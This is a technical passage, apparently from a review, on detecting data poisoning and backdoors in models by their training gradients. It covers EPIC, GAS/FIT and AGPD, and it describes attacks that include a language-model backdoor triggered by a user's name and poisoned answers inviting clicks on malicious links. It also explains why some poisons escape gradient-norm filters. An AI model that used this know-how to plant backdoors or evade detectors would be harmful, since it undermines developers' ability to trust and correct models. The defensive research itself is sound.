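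With random label flips, the individual poisoned examples probably had longer gradients than the clean ones. If about 29% of the labels on similar pictures are wrong, a well-fitted two-class model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.71. Its error is then 0.29 on a correctly labelled picture and 0.71 on a flipped one, so the flipped picture's gradient is about 2.5 times as long.

If the single poison's gradient had perfectly balanced those of the roughly 10,000 clean records, the ratio would have been about 10,000, so the measured ratio of 7.46 needs a different explanation. The thousands of clean gradients could cancel one another when averaged, while the poison's gradient had no other poison gradients to cancel it. The poison's gradient was longer than the average of the clean gradients, but it may not have been longer than a typical clean record's gradient.

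*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, found a similar gap in a deeper network, an 18-layer image classifier. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with the Blended attack, which mixes a faint trigger into the whole picture. The poisons' gradient norms were much larger than those of the clean examples at every proportion of poisons and every trigger strength tested, especially in the early epochs. According to the paper, the poisons come from many classes and look very different from one another, so large gradients are needed to move them all to the same label.

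However, an earlier version of *BackdoorBench* describes the quantity as the norm of the average gradient, which again depends on how closely the gradients align. Another measurement in the same experiment indicates that the poisons' gradients aligned closely. For each parameter, the researchers divided the squared mean of the gradient by its variance across examples, and this signal-to-noise ratio was much higher for poisons than for clean images.

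The signal-to-noise ratio, $r$, determines how much of the gradients' typical size survives averaging. The mean square of a set of numbers is its squared mean plus its variance, so

$$|\text{mean}| = \text{root mean square} \times \sqrt{\frac{r}{1+r}}$$

If $r$ were 1 for the poisons and 0.01 for the clean images on every parameter, averaging would leave 71% of the poisons' typical gradient size but only 10% of the clean images'. The poisons' average gradient would then be about seven times as long, even if the individual gradients in both groups were equally large. Alignment alone could therefore produce a gap like the one in *BackdoorBench*, although these values of $r$ are invented.

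The earlier version also reports that the poisons' gradient norm was smaller when there were more poisons or the trigger was stronger, and attributes both effects to easier learning. The balance condition would also produce the effect of the number of poisons, since the ratio at balance is 9 with 10% of the data poisoned and 999 with 0.1%.

### Poisons with much smaller gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoided the cancellation by computing the norm of each gradient first and taking the median of each group. At step $t$ of training, their gradient norm ratio is

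$$\text{GNR}_t = \frac{\operatorname{median}\{\lVert\nabla L_z(\theta_t)\rVert : z \text{ is a poison}\}}{\operatorname{median}\{\lVert\nabla L_z(\theta_t)\rVert : z \text{ is clean}\}}$$

In one experiment, networks were trained to distinguish the 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes in the CIFAR-10 training set. To imitate a crude backdoor, 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST were added and labelled as airplanes. Frogs and airplanes were chosen because networks trained on those photographs alone divided zeros almost evenly between the two classes, with an error rate of 47.5%. Networks trained with the 150 zeros included classified every test zero as an airplane.

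The zeros completely determined how the networks classified other zeros, yet their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. The gradient norm ratio closely followed the losses. A filter that removed the examples with the largest gradients would have discarded photographs of frogs and airplanes and kept most of the zeros.

Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the low losses to "group effects", the mutual reinforcement that the previous section described for backdoor poisons. The zeros look alike, look nothing like the photographs, and all have the same label, so after a few training steps the network predicts the label of nearly every zero with high confidence.

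The measurements were also unstable. Within the third epoch alone, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude. At some steps in training, it was higher than the photographs' loss. A defender who saved the network's parameters at one of those steps could have concluded that the poisons had large gradients, but saving them slightly later could have led to the opposite conclusion.

The task was deliberately easy, and the zeros were not optimised to do anything. But Hammoudeh and Lowd also looked at gradient norms in two published attacks. One used 50 clean-label poisons among 25,000 images to make a network previously trained on other classes classify a chosen image of a dog as a bird. The other put a short burst of white noise at the start of recordings of spoken digits, so that a speech recogniser would classify each digit as the next one up.

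In both attacks, an example's gradient norm poorly predicted whether it was poisoned. In the speech data, a group of clean recordings had gradient norms well above those of any poisoned example. Partly for this reason, the paper's detector, GAS, ignores gradient size and compares directions.

### How the difference changes during training

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) helps explain when backdoor poisons might have large gradients. The paper trained an image classifier on data poisoned by nine backdoor attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images. For all nine attacks, the loss on the poisons fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs. For six of them, the loss on the poisons was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster when there were more poisons.

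These measurements were of loss, but an example with a very low loss generally has a small gradient too, for the reasons in the previous section. Most poisons in these six attacks should therefore have had large gradients only briefly. The measurements are averages, however, and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* notes that some poisons could still have a high loss.

The loss curves in *BackdoorBench* mostly follow the same pattern, except for the BadNets attack, which uses a small patch as its trigger. The loss on BadNets poisons fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, even though the finished model had learned the backdoor well. The suggested reason is that random changes to training images, such as cropping, sometimes remove the patch. The poison is then an ordinary picture with the wrong label, and it would keep a large gradient for as long as the model classified it correctly.

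The Blended attack followed the usual pattern, so its poisons had a larger average gradient even though their loss fell quickly. The average depends on the directions of individual gradients as well as their sizes, so most of the poisons may have had small gradients that pointed in similar directions. A few poisons with very high losses could also have raised the average.

The difference in gradient size also depends on the network's starting point. If the network has already learned the clean data, its clean gradients are small, and an unfamiliar, mislabelled poison produces a large gradient immediately. A freshly initialised network predicts every label badly, so poisoned and clean examples start with gradients of roughly equal size. The table below follows two hypothetical two-class models. Each ratio is the poison's prediction error divided by the clean example's, which equals the ratio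 of their last-layer gradient norms if their features have the same norm.

| Stage | Retrained model: probability of the poison's label | Retrained model: probability of the clean label | Ratio | Fresh model: probability of the poison's label | Fresh model: probability of the clean label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.90 | 9.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Early | 0.40 | 0.90 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
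| Middle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In the retrained model, the poison's gradient starts nearly ten times as long as the clean one and ends about one-sixtieth as long. It is shorter at two of the four stages, so the average ratio of 4.1 gives the misleading impression that poisons have larger gradients. In the fresh model, the poison's gradient is never longer than the clean one. Hong's backdoor experiment used a retrained network, while Hammoudeh and Lowd fed their zeros to fresh ones, so some of the disagreement between their results is to be expected.

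Poisoned examples can still produce large gradients in a freshly initialized model if it learns the clean classes before the trigger. Models learn BadNets poisons slowly, which suggests that this happens. The ratio of poisoned to clean gradient norms would then start near 1, rise as the model became confident about the images' true classes, and fall once it had learned the trigger.

The fall in the poisons' gradient norms depends on whether the model can fit the poisons without fitting the clean data less well. A neural network can learn a trigger as an extra feature, and each additional poison with that trigger makes it easier to learn. A linear classifier cannot fit randomly flipped labels this way, because the mislabelled pictures look no different from the correctly labelled ones. The gradients of the flipped examples stay large while correct labels are in the majority. Adding more flips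 shrinks these gradients only by making the model less confident in the correct label.

Clean-label poisons may not have an early period of large gradients, since the network may already predict their labels. In the attack on the dog picture, the network was pretrained but had not yet learned the classes involved. It could not at first predict the labels of clean or poisoned images, so there was also no obvious reason for the poisons to stand out in that case.

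### Gradients in two branches of one network

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger ratios, but it compares different things. Its defence adds a short side branch to an image classifier, running from the input to the final layer. The branch is meant to absorb the backdoor so that the developer can remove it after training.

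To see how the two branches learned, they averaged the branches' predictions and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each branch's class scores. They divided the side branch's gradient norm by the main branch's and tracked this ratio over the first six epochs of training under eight attacks. The ratio began at about 1 for both poisoned and clean images. It stayed there for clean images but rose for poisoned ones, to more than 20 for BadNets and more than 1,000 for some clean-label attacks.

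Both norms in this ratio belong to the same example, so a value of 1,000 doesn't mean that a poison's gradient is 1,000 times as long as a clean image's. In a two-class model, the ratio works out as

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{side}} L\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\text{main}} L\rVert} = \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{p_m(1-p_m)}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the side and main branches give to the example's label. Suppose the side branch has learned the trigger and gives a poison's label a probability of 0.9, while the main branch gives it 0.001. The ratio is 90, but the two norms are only 0.14 and 0.0016. A clean image to which both branches give a probability of 0.5 has a ratio of 1 and a norm of 0.35 in each branch, so its gradients are longer than the poison's.

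The experiment supports the view that backdoors are simple patterns that networks learn quickly. Zhu and colleagues note that the difference is temporary, because the main branch will eventually learn the backdoor too unless the training procedure prevents it. They add that the gradient on a poisoned example shrinks once the side branch fits that example.

### Language models

The measurements so far come from models of images, shopping records and speech. In language models, one training example usually contains many predictions, because the model has to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. *GradSentry* gives the gradient for the final layer of weights, $W$, as a sum over $T$ tokens:

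$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - y_t)\,h_t^{\top}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution for token $t$, $y_t$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the list of features at that position. Each term is an outer product of error and features, as in an image classifier. The norm of the sum depends on how many tokens the model predicts badly and on whether their contributions reinforce or cancel each other.

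In the attacks tested for *GradSentry*, the poisoned answers contain an invitation to click a malicious link. A model that has not been fine-tuned on such answers is unlikely to predict those words, so the poisoned examples might well have large gradients at first. Clean answers that contain an obscure name or an unusual phrase might too.

The published *GradSentry* results don't show whether poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones, because the method removes size before it scores an example. It breaks the gradient matrix into separate components, measures their strengths, and divides each by the total, so multiplying a gradient by 100 would leave its score unchanged. The score measures how evenly the gradient is spread over the components, and the spread was more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones.

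### What the measurements leave open about detection

Computing the magnitude ratios above requires knowing which examples are poisoned, but a defender has only the norms. If poisoned examples have larger gradients early in training and smaller ones later, the defender also has to know whether to inspect the largest or smallest norms at a given point, which can depend on the attack. Small norms are hard to interpret because easy clean examples have small gradients too.

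A large ratio also doesn't show how many clean examples have larger gradients than the poisons, and a filter's precision depends on that number.

The size of a poison's gradient does not indicate how much harm it will do. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisons that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean data. The researchers instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts. Training on the poisons alone for the same number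 of steps did not have this effect.

Before fine-tuning begins, each poisoned list has the same gradient in the harmless training set as in the one that creates a backdoor, because the example and the model's parameters are the same. A score computed from that gradient alone therefore can't distinguish the two sets. The gradients can differ only after training on the other examples has changed the parameters.

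Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier mistook 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this figure to 60.5%.

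The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't determine which feature the model should use to predict the label. In the first dataset, every digit from 0 to 4 has both a patch and the label 7, so the model can learn to predict the label from the digit's shape. The additional clean digits rule this out, which leaves the patch as the better predictor.

Poisons can also strengthen or duplicate one another. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only which poisons an attack used, not how many, and its success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Gradient scores for individual examples did not reliably predict which sets of poisons were strongest.

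## Detection experiments on classifiers using gradient direction

A detector based on gradient direction needs a reference, because a direction is unusual only relative to something else. Yang and colleagues compare each training example with others that have the same label. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare it with an input that the finished model may be misclassifying because of an attack. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, compare it with an example known to be clean. The choice of reference affects which attacks a method can find and what a developer needs to use it.

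### Isolated gradients within a class

Yang and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of 500 poisons until they found the smallest set that made an attack work. The attack succeeds with these "effective poisons" alone and fails without them. When the network learned from scratch, 8% of the poisons were effective. In transfer learning, the developer freezes the earlier layers of a pretrained network and trains only a new last layer. About 90% of the poisons were effective in that setting, using an attack called Bullseye Polytope that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

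The proposed explanation is that attackers can change each image only slightly. When a model is trained from scratch, a poisoned image has to imitate a gradient with millions of entries, and few images can get close enough within the permitted changes. When only the last layer is trainable, the gradient has far fewer entries, and most images can get close enough.

The effective poisons also had little in common with one another. Each began as a different photograph, and its gradient took a different path away from the gradients of the rest of its class and towards the target's. Within a few epochs, before the model had learned to misclassify the target, these gradients had become isolated. The ineffective poisons stayed in large groups with similar gradients.

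Po

ison gradients can all resemble the target's gradient without resembling each other. Suppose 40 poisons have gradients of norm 1, each with a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and the rest of each gradient points in an unrelated direction. Any two of them have a cosine similarity of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But their unrelated parts mostly cancel when training adds the gradients up, and the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the target's gradient. The attack requires only that the sum align with the target's gradient. If each poison had a similarity of 0.95 with the target, any two poisons would have a similarity of at least 0.8, and they would form a cluster.

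EPIC, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on this finding, drops isolated examples while the network is training:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, called medoids, equal to between 10% and 30% of the data.
3. Assign every example to the medoid with the nearest gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
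5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat from step 2.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, the medoids are the set $S$ of the chosen size that minimises

$$\sum_i \min_{j \in S} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

which is the total distance from the examples to their nearest medoids. Finding the best set would take too long, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always choosing the example that reduces the total most. An example far from all the others contributes a large distance until it becomes a medoid itself. The procedure therefore tends to choose it, finds that no other example is assigned to it, and drops it.

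These distances depend on gradient size as well as direction. Suppose four examples in a class have the gradients (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1), and two more have (3, 0) and (0, 3). With three medoids, EPIC would choose one from the group of four and both of the long gradients, and would then drop the long ones. But (3, 0) points in the same direction as (0.1, 0), so a method based on cosine similarity would treat those two as identical.

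EPIC also saves compute by replacing the full gradient with the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, which for a linear layer with weights $W$ is $W^{\top}(p-y)$. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns to predict the label. Any two gradients near zero are close together, whatever their directions, so a poison that the model already fits almost perfectly will have many well-fitted clean examples as neighbours, and EPIC is unlikely to drop it.

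Yang and colleagues tried simpler filters, which dropped examples with losses above 1 or 2, or examples whose labels the model gave a probability below 0.25 or 0.5. These filters discarded more clean images than EPIC and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. Effective poisons did not have consistently high losses, because at different points in training they could lie within their own class, within the target's class or on the boundary between them.

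The main test used 100 published sets of gradient-matching poisons, each with 500 altered images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in 45% of cases after ordinary training and in 1% with EPIC. However, EPIC also reduced accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%, nearly doubling the error rate.

| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | Attack success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
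|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.68% | 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 92.24% | 92.38% |

*Poison Frogs!* introduced the feature collision attack. EPIC did not reduce accuracy with pretrained networks, probably because they already separated the classes well and did not need the clean images that EPIC dropped. In training from scratch, the loss of accuracy depended on the number of medoids. With 10% of the data as medoids, the gradient matching attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.50%. With 30%, the success rate was 0.7% and accuracy was 87.05%.

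EPIC also worked when the attacker could change the images more. Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted change to each pixel in 20 gradient-matching attacks. In a shorter, 40-epoch training run, 90% of these attacks succeeded without EPIC. EPIC reduced the success rate to 10% with the smallest set of medoids and to zero with 20% of the data as medoids.

Adversarial poisoning, a rival defence that creates new poisons during training to make the model resistant to them, was about as effective as EPIC. In 40-epoch runs against the ordinary gradient-matching attack, its middle setting gave a 1% attack success rate and 90.67% accuracy, compared with 2.7% and 90.92% for EPIC's mildest setting. Training took 22 minutes with EPIC and about two hours with adversarial poisoning.

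EPIC performed worst against Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor attack tested. Sleeper Agent uses gradient matching to install a backdoor, so its poisons don't contain the trigger and their labels look correct. Simpler backdoors such as BadNets could be harder for EPIC. Their poisons share a trigger and a label, which probably gives them similar gradients, and EPIC keeps any group of examples whose gradients are close together.

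Yang and colleagues also proved a result about training after examples have been dropped. It assumes that the squared norm of the training gradient is always at least $2\mu$ times the loss, for some positive constant $\mu$. If dropping examples changes the norm of the gradient by at most $\rho$, and the norm never exceeds $\nabla_{\max}$, then after $t$ steps

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le (1-\eta\mu)^t \mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \frac{2\rho\nabla_{\max} - \rho^2}{2\mu}$$

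The first term shrinks with each step, as it would in training on all the data. The second term comes from dropping examples and is small when $\rho$ is small. Since $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the whole training set, including the poisons, the theorem gives some assurance about how well the model will learn, but it doesn't show that EPIC will find the poisons.

### Similarity to a suspect prediction

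Poisons that resemble one another are easier to find with gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), Hammoudeh and Lowd's method. GAS starts from one input and looks for training examples whose gradients repeatedly pointed in the same direction as that input's gradient. If an attack caused the model's prediction for that input, many of the highest-scoring examples should be poisons.

GAS is a modified version of TracInCP, the estimate of one example's influence on another that adds up dot products of their gradients over several checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd replace each gradient with its unit vector, a change they call renormalisation, so that the dot product becomes a cosine similarity:

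$$\text{GAS}(z_i, \hat z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \cdot \frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot \hat g^{(t)}}{\lVert g_i^{(t)} \rVert \, \lVert \hat g^{(t)} \rVert}$$

Here $g_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient of training example $i$ at checkpoint $t$, $\hat g^{(t)}$ is the gradient of the input under investigation, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. The input's true label may be unknown, so its gradient uses the label the finished model predicts.

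Suppose the input's gradient has norm 1 at some checkpoint. A poisoned example has a gradient norm of 0.001 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the input, while a clean photograph has a gradient norm of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.05. If we ignore the learning rate and batch size, TracInCP gives the poisoned example a score of 0.0009 and the photograph 0.05, so the photograph appears to have more than fifty times as much influence. GAS gives the poisoned example 0.9 and the photograph 0.05.

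Scaling the input's own gradient also affects the ranking because it changes the weight of each checkpoint. That gradient tends to be longest early in training and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label from its final one. Without scaling, those checkpoints could dominate the total even though the model had not yet learned the behaviour the developer wants to explain.

Hammoudeh and Lowd first tried renormalisation on the task with handwritten zeros among photographs of frogs and airplanes. They trained 30 networks and gave each method one test zero per network, asking for a ranking of the training images by influence. None of four standard influence methods consistently placed the zeros in its top five, and one of them ranked frogs highest. With renormalisation, all four did so consistently. The area under the precision-recall curve rose by a factor of up to 25, and GAS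 had the highest score. (A random ranking would have scored about 0.015, because zeros made up about 1.5% of the images.)

Comparing GAS with TracInCP is one of the most direct tests of gradient size against direction, because both use the same gradients from the same checkpoints. Any difference in their rankings comes from GAS removing gradient size. Hammoudeh and Lowd don't conclude that large gradients are unimportant. Examples with large gradients can have large effects on a model, but they often affect many predictions, while a targeted attack depends on examples that strongly affect only a few.

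Renormalisation also helped when there was no attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd took images that a network sometimes misclassified, removed the training examples that each method ranked most influential, and retrained the network. Removing the examples ranked highest by the renormalised methods raised the misclassification rate at least as much as removing those ranked highest by the original methods. Ordinary training data can therefore contain groups of influential examples that methods based on unscaled gradients rank too low.

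A variant called GAS-L scales each layer's gradient separately. This prevents the first and last layers, which can account for most of a gradient's norm, from also determining most of its direction.

#### Finding the attacked input

GAS needs an input to investigate, and a developer may not know which one an attacker targeted. FIT, a framework that Hammoudeh and Lowd built around GAS, searches a set of candidate inputs and computes the influence of every training example on each one. Most examples have little influence on an ordinary input, and their scores roughly follow a bell curve. A targeted input also has a group of scores far out in the upper tail.

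FIT measures that tail by subtracting the median influence from each score and dividing by a measure of spread based on the differences between pairs of scores. A few extreme values barely affect either the median or this measure. If the median were 0.02 and the spread 0.05, for example, a training example with an influence of 0.42 would have an anomaly score of 8. FIT then ranks the candidates by their tenth-highest anomaly score. Using the tenth instead of the highest means that one odd training example can't make an innocent input look suspicious, but it also means that FIT may miss an attack with fewer than ten poisons. (Hammoudeh and Lowd used the second-highest score for one of their four attacks.)

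The experiments covered a backdoor in spoken digits, a backdoor in CIFAR-10 images, and targeted attacks on text and images. The image backdoor changed one pixel, changed four pixels, or added faint noise to the whole picture. The text attack altered words in training examples to make a language model with 125 million parameters misjudge whether a chosen film review was positive. The text test had one attacked review and 125 others as candidate targets, and the targeted image test had one attacked image and 450 others.

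FIT ranked the attacked inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors and the text attack. In the targeted image attack, its area under the precision-recall curve averaged more than 0.8. With only one attacked input, this measure is 1 divided by that input's rank, so the attacked image was usually at or near the top.

After FIT identifies an input, it removes the training examples with the highest anomaly scores, retrains the model and repeats these steps until the prediction for that input changes. The table shows the average results with GAS when the procedure started from an input known to be under attack.

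| Attack | Poisons in the training data | Attack success before removal | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21 to 28 among about 3,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 150 among 10,000 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Targeted text attack | 50 among about 67,400 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
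| Targeted image attack | 50 among 25,000 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The attack's success rate on the input under investigation always fell to zero because the procedure stops only when the prediction changes. The number of clean examples removed is therefore more informative. FIT removed the most clean examples in the image backdoor attack, where it took out about 49 clean images and 131 poisons. In the targeted image attack, removing about 33 of the 50 poisons and about five clean images was enough to change the prediction.

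Removing the poisons identified from a single attacked input also protected other inputs. The speech backdoor's success rate across all attacked recordings fell from 100% to 4.7%, and the image backdoor's fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. With GAS-L, the rates fell to 6.5% and 6.7%, respectively.

The Deep k-NN defence removes training images whose neighbours in feature space mostly have a different label. Its developers reported that it removed 4.3% of the clean data on average against the same targeted image attack. FIT removed about one two-hundredth as much, but it had the advantage of being given the input to examine.

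The method's main limit is that it needs a suspect input. A developer screening data before release would have to guess the attacker's target or trigger, and FIT can't find a backdoor if no candidate contains the trigger. The method is better suited to investigating a deployed model, where developers can examine inputs that led to errors or serious consequences.

Every experiment also included a successful attack. FIT ranks candidates from most to least suspicious, so some input comes first even if the training data are clean. If that input's prediction were correct, the removal procedure would delete examples that rightly supported it until the model got the input wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much data the procedure can remove and having a person review any case that would exceed the limit.

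They also expect the method to work poorly when poisoned examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because influential examples would then be too common to look like outliers.

### The direction of activation gradients

Yuan and colleagues tested their detector, AGPD, mainly on datasets in which 5% or 10% of the examples were poisoned. AGPD needs no attacked input, but the developer must have at least one clean example from each class. It also uses a different kind of gradient.

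Unlike the parameter gradients in the earlier sections, an activation gradient describes how the model's output would change if an activation, the output of a layer for a particular input, changed while the parameters stayed fixed. AGPD uses the score $f_y$ that the model gives to the labelled class before the softmax function. In an image network, each layer has several channels, and each channel has a value at every position in a grid. AGPD averages the gradient over the $H \times W$ positions, which leaves one number per channel:

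$$g^{(l)}(x,y) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial h^{(l)}_{:,i,j}}$$

where $h^{(l)}_{:,i,j}$ holds the values of all the channels in layer $l$ at position $(i,j)$.

This is the gradient of a score rather than the loss, so it does not contain the prediction error $p-y$ and need not shrink as the model becomes confident about a poisoned example. AGPD also ignores the gradient's size and uses only angles.

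Two examples with the same label can have different activation gradients because most networks contain units that switch on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and the class score is

$$f = 2\max(0, a+b) + 3\max(0, a-b)$$

For the activations (2, 1), both terms are active, the score is 9 and the gradient is (5, −1). For (1, 2), only the first term is active, the score is 6 and the gradient is (2, 2). Both scores are high, but the gradients are 56 degrees apart. If the first pair of activations doubled to (4, 2), the score would double to 18 while the gradient stayed at (5, −1). The method has to use earlier layers because no units switch on or off after the input to a linear last layer, so every example with the same label has the same activation gradient there.

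Yuan and colleagues reasoned that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned images in the attacked class similar internal representations, because it has to predict the same label for both. But the images themselves are very different, so the network should process them differently, and the activation gradients may reveal this.

#### Finding the class and its poisons

AGPD first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, it then takes a clean reference image and measures the angle between the reference's activation gradient and that of every training image with the same label. Yuan and colleagues call the distribution of these angles the gradient circular distribution. The angles were close together in clean classes but more spread out in an attacked class, where poisoned and clean images formed separate groups.

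To measure the spread, AGPD finds the image $x_*$ whose gradient is furthest in angle from that of the clean reference $x_0$. It then compares every image with both:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos(g_i, g_0) - \cos(g_i, g_*)\big)^2}$$

In a clean class, an image might have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the reference and 0.90 with the furthest image, a difference of 0.05. In an attacked class, the furthest image is likely to be a poison. If each image had a similarity of 0.95 with the representative of its own group and 0.20 with the other, every difference would have an absolute value of 0.75, and $\rho$ would also be 0.75.

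AGPD then checks whether any class has a much larger $\rho$ than the others, judged by its distance from the median. It does this at each layer and uses the layer where a class stands out most, which was usually one of the later intermediate layers. This comparison can fail if every class is under attack, because none stands out. In that case AGPD flags any class whose $\rho$ exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.3.

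Within a flagged class, each image gets a score for its closeness to the clean reference:

$$s_i = \frac{1-\cos(g_i, g_*)}{\big(1-\cos(g_i, g_*)\big) + \big(1-\cos(g_i, g_0)\big)}$$

An image with a similarity of 0.99 to the furthest image and 0.20 to the clean reference scores 0.01, while one with similarities of 0.20 and 0.95 scores 0.94. AGPD removes images that score below 0.05, finds the new furthest image and repeats until the class is empty. It then finds the round when the distribution of scores stabilized, and treats only the images removed by then as poisons.

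#### Results on backdoor attacks

The main experiments covered twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Poisons made up 10% of the data in most attacks and 5% in clean-label attacks. The developer had ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, AGPD found 96.66% of the poisons on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 99.92% and wrongly flagged 0.14%.

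The closest competitor was SCAn, which analyses activations instead of their gradients. Its average recall was 72.82% on CIFAR-10 and 79.05% on Tiny ImageNet, and it flagged very few clean images. Another method, CD, had a higher recall of 76.76% on CIFAR-10 but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean images.

SCAn did well on most of the CIFAR-10 attacks, but its average recall was pulled down by three of the twelve, in which it found no poisons. AGPD found at least 97% in each of those three. On the other nine, SCAn's average recall was 97.1%, slightly higher than AGPD's 96.1%, so AGPD's advantage on CIFAR-10 came from the three attacks that SCAn missed. In one of these, a clean-label attack called CTRL, the activations of poisons and clean images overlapped, yet AGPD still found 99.76% of the poisons. This is good evidence that activation gradients can contain information that is hard to get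 from the activations themselves. The other two attacks that SCAn missed assigned a different false label to each class, so every class was under attack.

AGPD also did well against five attacks that used several target classes at once, with an average recall of 97.42%. SCAn again found no poisons. A simpler method that clusters activations found 86.88% of the poisons, so gradients were not essential in these cases.

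AGPD was weaker against some attacks with more varied triggers. On CIFAR-10, it found 88.25% of the poisons in an attack that gives each image its own trigger and 89.32% in one designed to make poisons and clean images overlap in activation space. It also found only 90.06% of the BadNets poisons.

Filtering can prevent a working backdoor even when it misses one poison in ten. Yuan and colleagues retrained networks on the filtered CIFAR-10 data for nine of the attacks. With BadNets, 10% of the poisons remained, about 500 images, but the attack succeeded only 1.41% of the time. The success rate was below 5% for eight of the attacks and 9.67% for the ninth, which varied its trigger. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of its previous level.

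These experiments used far more poison than many of those described earlier. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a single target class, roughly half of the images with the target label were poisons. In Tiny ImageNet, which has far fewer clean images per class, poisons outnumbered clean images in the target class by about twenty to one. A class with this much poison should be relatively easy to recognise.

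Yuan and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on CIFAR-10. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, AGPD's recall was still around 90% for most attacks, while SCAn found almost nothing. But when poisons are rarer, the same false alarm rate lowers precision more. If AGPD still flagged 0.17% of clean images, it would find about 225 of the 250 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 85 clean ones, for a precision of 73%. With 10% of the data poisoned, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 98%.

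The choice of network also affected false alarms. With VGG-19, AGPD's average recall on CIFAR-10 was still 96.46%, but it wrongly flagged 1.87% of clean images, about eleven times as many as with the previous network. For one attack, it wrongly flagged 8.17%. In tests on traffic signs, photographs of textures and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, average recall was between 93.78% and 99.61%, and false-alarm rates were at most 1.43%.

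AGPD needed few clean images. With one per class, its recall stayed above 90% for many attacks, and the clean images could even come from a different dataset with the same classes. Adding more clean images mainly reduced false alarms. In a separate comparison on four attacks, a detector called CT, which does not compare gradient directions, had similar recall to AGPD but used 2,000 clean images instead of 100.

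All of these attacks were backdoors, which gives AGPD two advantages. The poisons usually share a label, and there are enough of them to change the distribution of angles in a class. A targeted attack with 50 poisons among 5,000 images in a class would change that distribution much less, and most of those poisons might not behave like the effective ones that Yang and colleagues identified.

### Checking new labels for suspicious examples

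A developer can also use gradient direction to decide which suspicious examples to keep. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, studied networks that learn a series of image-classification tasks, with 5% of the images in each task poisoned. Their system first divides each class into two groups by comparing features, and usually sets aside the more compact group as suspicious. It then gives each suspicious image the label that the model predicts for it, and compares the resulting gradient with a reference gradient for that label. The image returns to the training data only if

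$$1 - \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold set in advance.

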